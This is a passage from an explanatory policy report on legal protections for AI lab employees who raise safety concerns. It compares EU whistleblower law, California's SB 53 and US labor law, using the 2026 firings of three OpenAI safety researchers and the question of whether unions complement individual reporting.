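It is hard to judge how well the tool works. The European Commission does not say on the tool's page how many people have used it. The Directive requires member states to send the Commission annual statistics where they are available centrally, but these cover reports to national authorities, not to the AI Office.

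Employees also need to choose the right tool. The AI Office has a separate complaints tool that anyone can use, but it requires users to give their name and does not accept complaints about general-purpose models under Article 55, as PPC Land reports.

### Dependence on national law

The Directive requires member states to pass their own whistleblower laws. Employees generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so a fired researcher must sue under national law. All member states had adopted such laws by July 2025, according to Koivula and Koch, but in 2024 the Commission reported shortcomings in several of them, including in their protection against retaliation.

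In mid-2025, Koivula and Koch also wrote that member states had yet to add the AI Act to these laws. Ireland, where several large AI companies have offices, had not designated anyone to receive reports about AI. Some states may have caught up since then. If a national law's list of covered EU rules omits the AI Act, an employee would have to argue that Article 87 supplies the missing protection. Koivula and Koch expected employees to be better protected when reporting to national authorities than when reporting directly to EU bodies, but they wrote before the AI Office launched its tool.

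Member states may also go further than the Directive. France's main whistleblower law, Sapin II, protects good-faith reports of any breach of EU law, so it did not need an update to cover the AI Act. It also protects reports of a threat to the general interest, even if nobody has broken a law.

### Staff employed in California

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A decision made in San Francisco can therefore breach the Act, and an employee there may report the breach through the AI Office's tool.

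That employee probably has no protection against retaliation under EU law. AIWI says the Directive protects people whose contracts are governed by EU law, which would exclude most staff in California. Koivula and Koch write that it covers both people who work in the EU under a foreign contract and people who work elsewhere under an EU contract. The Directive's text doesn't settle the question, but national laws provide its remedies, and a California court is unlikely to apply French employment law to a job in San Francisco.

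US law does not fill this gap. Section 1102.5 covers violations of federal, state and local rules, so it would not cover a breach of the AI Act alone. SB 53 and the federal bill do not list the AI Office as a recipient of reports. AIWI notes that an employee might qualify for whistleblower protection through the US Securities and Exchange Commission if the company misled its shareholders. Otherwise, someone in California who reports only to the AI Office has to rely on anonymity.

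### The two cases in Paris and San Francisco

Suppose that the company in both cases sells its models in the EU, and that the model in question exceeds the 10^25 threshold.

In Case A, where the company skipped a test it had promised in its framework, an employee in Paris has strong protection. Article 55 of the AI Act requires state-of-the-art evaluations, and a company that signed the Code relies on its framework to show that it complies. Skipping the test may not breach the Act, because the company may have promised more than the Act requires. But an employee in any job would usually have reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, and could report it to the company, a French authority or the AI Office. If the company then fired the employee, it would have to prove that it had justified grounds. The main exception is a model released before August 2025, whose provider may not have to comply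 yet.

The researcher in San Francisco can send the same evidence to the AI Office, but would have to rely on US law for protection. If the model took between 10^25 and 10^26 operations to train, the AI Office could penalize the company for inadequate testing, but SB 53 would not require the company to follow its framework for that model. The researcher could be reporting a breach of EU law without clear protection in either the US or the EU.

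In Case B, where the company ran every test but the next model still seems dangerous, the Directive protects the Paris employee only if there is reason to think the company's assessment or safeguards fall short of Article 55. Evidence of a danger that the tests could not detect might be enough. If the company studied that danger and gave a defensible reason for accepting it, the Directive probably does not protect the employee. Sapin II could still protect the employee for reporting a threat to the general interest, but an employee in a member state that adopted only the Directive's minimum would not have that protection.

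The San Francisco researcher in Case B may warn the AI Office anonymously, and the office could ask to examine the model once the Act applies to that model. If the company discovers who sent the warning, EU law is unlikely to protect the researcher. Reporting to the California Attorney General would be safer, if SB 53 covers both the researcher's job and the danger.

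## Does protecting individuals make collective organizing more or less necessary?

Whistleblower laws protect people who give information to recipients named in the law. Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that was partly about their contact with outside groups that no US law names as recipients. By then, employees at several labs had begun to press their demands as a group.

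### The OpenAI firings

OpenAI said the three fired employees "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Before firing them, OpenAI reportedly inspected their personal phones and found that their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety group Redwood Research, deleted messages automatically (Constantin, *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*, 2026).

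The researchers give a different account. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact when Redwood and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, examined the company's internal records of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak says OpenAI gave only one reason, "the way I communicated with METR", and put nothing in writing. Balesni says the company complained that he spoke too much to outside safety organizations, and he denies sharing its intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. She had needed that inbox for earlier work and could not get the IT department to remove her access. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, Koch (2026) reports that Wang also says she opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes.

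From both sides' accounts, contact with outside groups seems to have played some part, but the two sides disagree about whether it was authorized. The three maintain that they never went beyond "the mandates of our jobs". OpenAI had published no detailed evidence by mid-October, so outsiders could not tell who was right.

Even if the researchers are right, US whistleblower law probably does not protect what they told METR. Section 1102.5, SB 53 and the proposed federal bill all cover disclosures to public authorities and people inside the company, and METR is neither. Charlie Bullock of LawAI knows of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety groups and thinks there probably shouldn't be one, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*.

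Koch and the co-authors see a contradiction in OpenAI's conduct. Altman had praised "employee-like access" for independent evaluators in September, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had signed a White House accord that commits companies to work with an independent evaluator. The firings came two days after the accord. A company that gives an evaluator access can still decide later that an employee told the evaluator too much, and no statute protects the employee.

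The three would have a better claim if they could connect the firings to a warning they gave inside OpenAI. California law covers reports to superiors, and safety researchers are probably covered employees under SB 53. They allege that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, but to win they would have to point to a particular warning about a violation of law or a catastrophic risk.

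News coverage through the end of October mentions no legal claim by the three researchers. Pressure on OpenAI came instead from Congress, where twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked on October 29 what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They requested answers by November 13, but individual members of Congress cannot compel a company to reply.

### What labor law adds

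Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act (1935) gives most private-sector employees the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection", with or without a union. This is called concerted activity. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court sided with seven non-union machine-shop workers who had been fired for walking out because their shop was bitterly cold. Their employer had to take them back.

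Unlike the whistleblower statutes, Section 7 does not list who may receive a complaint. Employees may take a dispute about working conditions to legislators, the press or the public. A group of researchers could therefore complain to a newspaper, or to METR, about a company rule that punishes people for raising concerns, as long as they disclosed no trade secrets.

The Act can also limit what a company puts in its contracts. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, held that employers may not even offer severance agreements with broad confidentiality or non-disparagement terms that require employees to give up these rights. OpenAI's old exit agreements might have violated this rule. However, the current Board is revisiting precedents and could overturn decisions that favored employees, including this one.

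The main obstacle for lab employees is that Section 7 protects people who act in their own interests as employees, and a model's danger to the public may not count as such an interest. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), the Board denied protection to two nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home, because they were acting for the residents, not themselves. The Supreme Court had earlier allowed a television station to fire technicians who handed out leaflets attacking its programs without mentioning their labor dispute (*NLRB v. Electrical Workers*, 1953). Both precedents would weigh against lab employees who handed out a leaflet calling a new model dangerous without mentioning working conditions.

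Section 7 therefore protects lab employees more clearly when they ask for a ban on retaliation, or for enough time to test properly, than when they ask the company to delay a release. Much of the 2024 Right to Warn letter concerned contracts and retaliation, so it fits Section 7 fairly well.

The Act also excludes independent contractors and supervisors. A supervisor is anyone who uses independent judgment to hire, discipline, assign or direct other employees on the company's behalf. Courts also exclude managers who set company policy. Many of a lab's most influential researchers lead teams, so the Act may not cover them.

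Employees who strike have some protection, but those who stay at work and refuse particular tasks generally do not. An engineer who declined to train one model while continuing to work on others could lose their job. If employees strike for better terms, the company may hire permanent replacements.

Employees cannot sue under Section 7. They must file a charge with the Board within six months, and its general counsel decides whether to pursue the case. The usual remedy is reinstatement with back pay. The three OpenAI researchers have until around the start of April 2027 to file, but they would have to show that they acted together over working conditions. Discussing a model's behavior with METR does not obviously qualify.

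### What employees have achieved together

The largest collective action so far is the "pacing the frontier" letter of July 2026, which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed after the Hugging Face breach. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They argued that society "may need the option to buy time", a milder request than an immediate slowdown, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

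OpenAI and Anthropic both responded warmly, and Altman said around the same time that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", but none of this bound either company to anything. The signatories also included OpenAI's chief scientist, some of Anthropic's cofounders, and vice presidents at Meta and Google. Since some executives had already agreed, the letter is weak evidence that staff can influence reluctant ones.

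A dispute over political donations is a better test of that. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some OpenAI researchers had openly criticized. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which draws on internal Slack messages, credits the employees with the reversal.

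Staff also told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an independent auditing bill in California. The extent of the employees' influence is uncertain. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's policy positions are based on what it sees in its own technology, and Curi's sources say executives were also adapting to a political backlash against AI.

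In April 2026, more than 600 Google employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to refuse any Pentagon contract that would use the company's AI for classified work. The following month, UK staff at Google DeepMind voted to unionize, partly out of concern that the company was supplying AI to militaries, according to *The Tech Workers Building A.I. are Scared of It, Too* (2026). *AI worker power is near its peak*, from the newsletter Obsolete, describes the vote as the first of its kind at a frontier AI company.

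The union drive at DeepMind involves about 1,200 staff in London and falls under UK law. If an employer refuses to deal with a British union, the union can seek compulsory recognition, but this only obliges the employer to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. DeepMind could therefore decline to discuss military contracts even if a recognized union raised them.

American labs have nothing comparable. Silicon Valley's white-collar workers have mostly avoided organized labor, as KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) notes.

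### When one report is enough

One argument is that good whistleblower laws make organizing less necessary. Union organizers have to win over a majority of their colleagues, and a petition needs enough signatures to matter. A single researcher can send evidence to a regulator quickly, without telling anyone at the company, even if everyone else there disagrees.

The regulator may have powers that no group of employees has. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI around the time of the firings, as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks from the company's models. An engineer with relevant documents could help such an inquiry more than a petition with a thousand signatures would.

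This argument works well in Case A, where the company skipped a test it had promised. One report of that fact can show a violation, and if the company is a large frontier developer, the Attorney General can then seek a penalty. Colleagues could add evidence, but the Attorney General does not need their support.

### When information is not the problem

In Case B, the company has followed every rule and the researcher still thinks its next model is dangerous. The researcher may have nothing secret to disclose. The company may have published its test results, and the regulator may have read them but lack the power to act. The researcher wants the company to stop or wait, but whistleblower laws give employees no right to demand that or to refuse to work on the model.

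Something similar happened at OpenAI months before the Hugging Face breach. Two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast to ship the models on time, according to the House Democrats' letter, which cites the New York Times. A ban on retaliation would have kept the two employees in their jobs but would not have changed the executives' answer. A report to the Attorney General might have had more effect, if the danger was grave enough to qualify under SB 53, so the employees may still have had other options as individuals.

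Unlike a single employee, a group can threaten to withdraw labor the company needs. *Obsolete* calls this one of the main ways to influence the industry in the absence of legislation, because the people who train the best models are so hard to replace. It also warns that this leverage is temporary, since those people are building systems that could do their jobs. Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, also argued for unionizing in November 2026.

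The pay figures support the first part of the argument. Competition for staff in 2025 pushed pay packages for the most elite researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Curi, and one OpenAI investor said that chief executives must prioritize safety and embrace regulation to keep their best people. But few employees have that bargaining power. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the same week that news of Brockman's retreat came out, and a company that needs to keep its best model builders may still be willing to lose some of the employees who sign a letter.

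### How each supports the other

Legal protection and collective organizing also each provide protection that the other lacks. Legal protection makes organizing safer. People who expect to be fired for speaking up will rarely sign their names, as the anonymous signatures on the Right to Warn letter suggest. Wang described the October firings as a message to remaining employees that "you could be next". If employees take that seriously, they may become less willing to report or organize.

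Organizing can also make it safer for an individual to report. *Unions for AI safety*, a post on an effective altruism forum, points out that unions often protect and support employees who report safety violations. A union can pay for a lawyer before the employee reports anything. It can also bring a concern to management on behalf of all its members, which hides who raised it. That helps most when a company has an anonymous reporting channel but only a few people could have known the facts.

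The largest benefit would probably come from a union contract. Such contracts usually replace at-will employment with a rule that the company may dismiss people only for just cause, and let the union challenge a dismissal before a neutral arbitrator. If OpenAI's researchers had had such a contract, the company would have had to give its reasons and defend them. Korbak would not have needed to show that METR was a protected recipient, or that any report had been made. Unionized employees in the United States can also insist on having a representative present when the company questions them in an investigation that could lead to discipline.

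Organizing could also help employees whom SB 53's narrow definition of a covered employee leaves out. A researcher in that position could take evidence of a danger to a colleague on the safety team. That only helps if the two know and trust each other, and the researcher would still be exposed if the company traced the information back. The EU Directive partly solves this problem by also protecting people who help a whistleblower, but SB 53 does not mention such helpers.

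### Would organized staff choose safety?

The case for organizing assumes that employees would use their power to make AI safer. But they also own shares in the companies and could lose a great deal of money if a model is delayed. Participants in *What if AI safety employees unionised*, a LessWrong discussion, thought that few lab employees would risk their unvested stock options, and that anyone who resigns in protest gives up all bargaining power over the company. The point about stock options is weaker for the most sought-after researchers, who Curi reports have negotiated favorable vesting schedules, but it probably still holds for most of their colleagues.

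A union also doesn't have to agree with its company's safety team. A commenter on *Unions for AI safety?* wrote that workers often campaign over dangers to themselves but much less often over harm to others, such as pollution. The same commenter expected safety-minded people to gather at the companies that already care most about safety, leaving fewer to organize at the others. A union at one of those other companies might bargain for pay and job security and lobby against regulation that threatened either.

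Encouragingly, the best-known employee campaigns of 2026 at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google asked their employers or the government for more caution. But people with strong views are the first to sign a letter, and a union would also have to represent everyone else. Nobody yet knows what a majority of staff at a frontier lab would vote for.

The commenter's last objection is that companies may stop hiring people who express concern about safety if managers come to associate that concern with slowing the company down. The lab would then lose its likely organizers and whistleblowers. US labor law forbids employers from rejecting applicants for supporting a union, but not for seeming too worried about AI.
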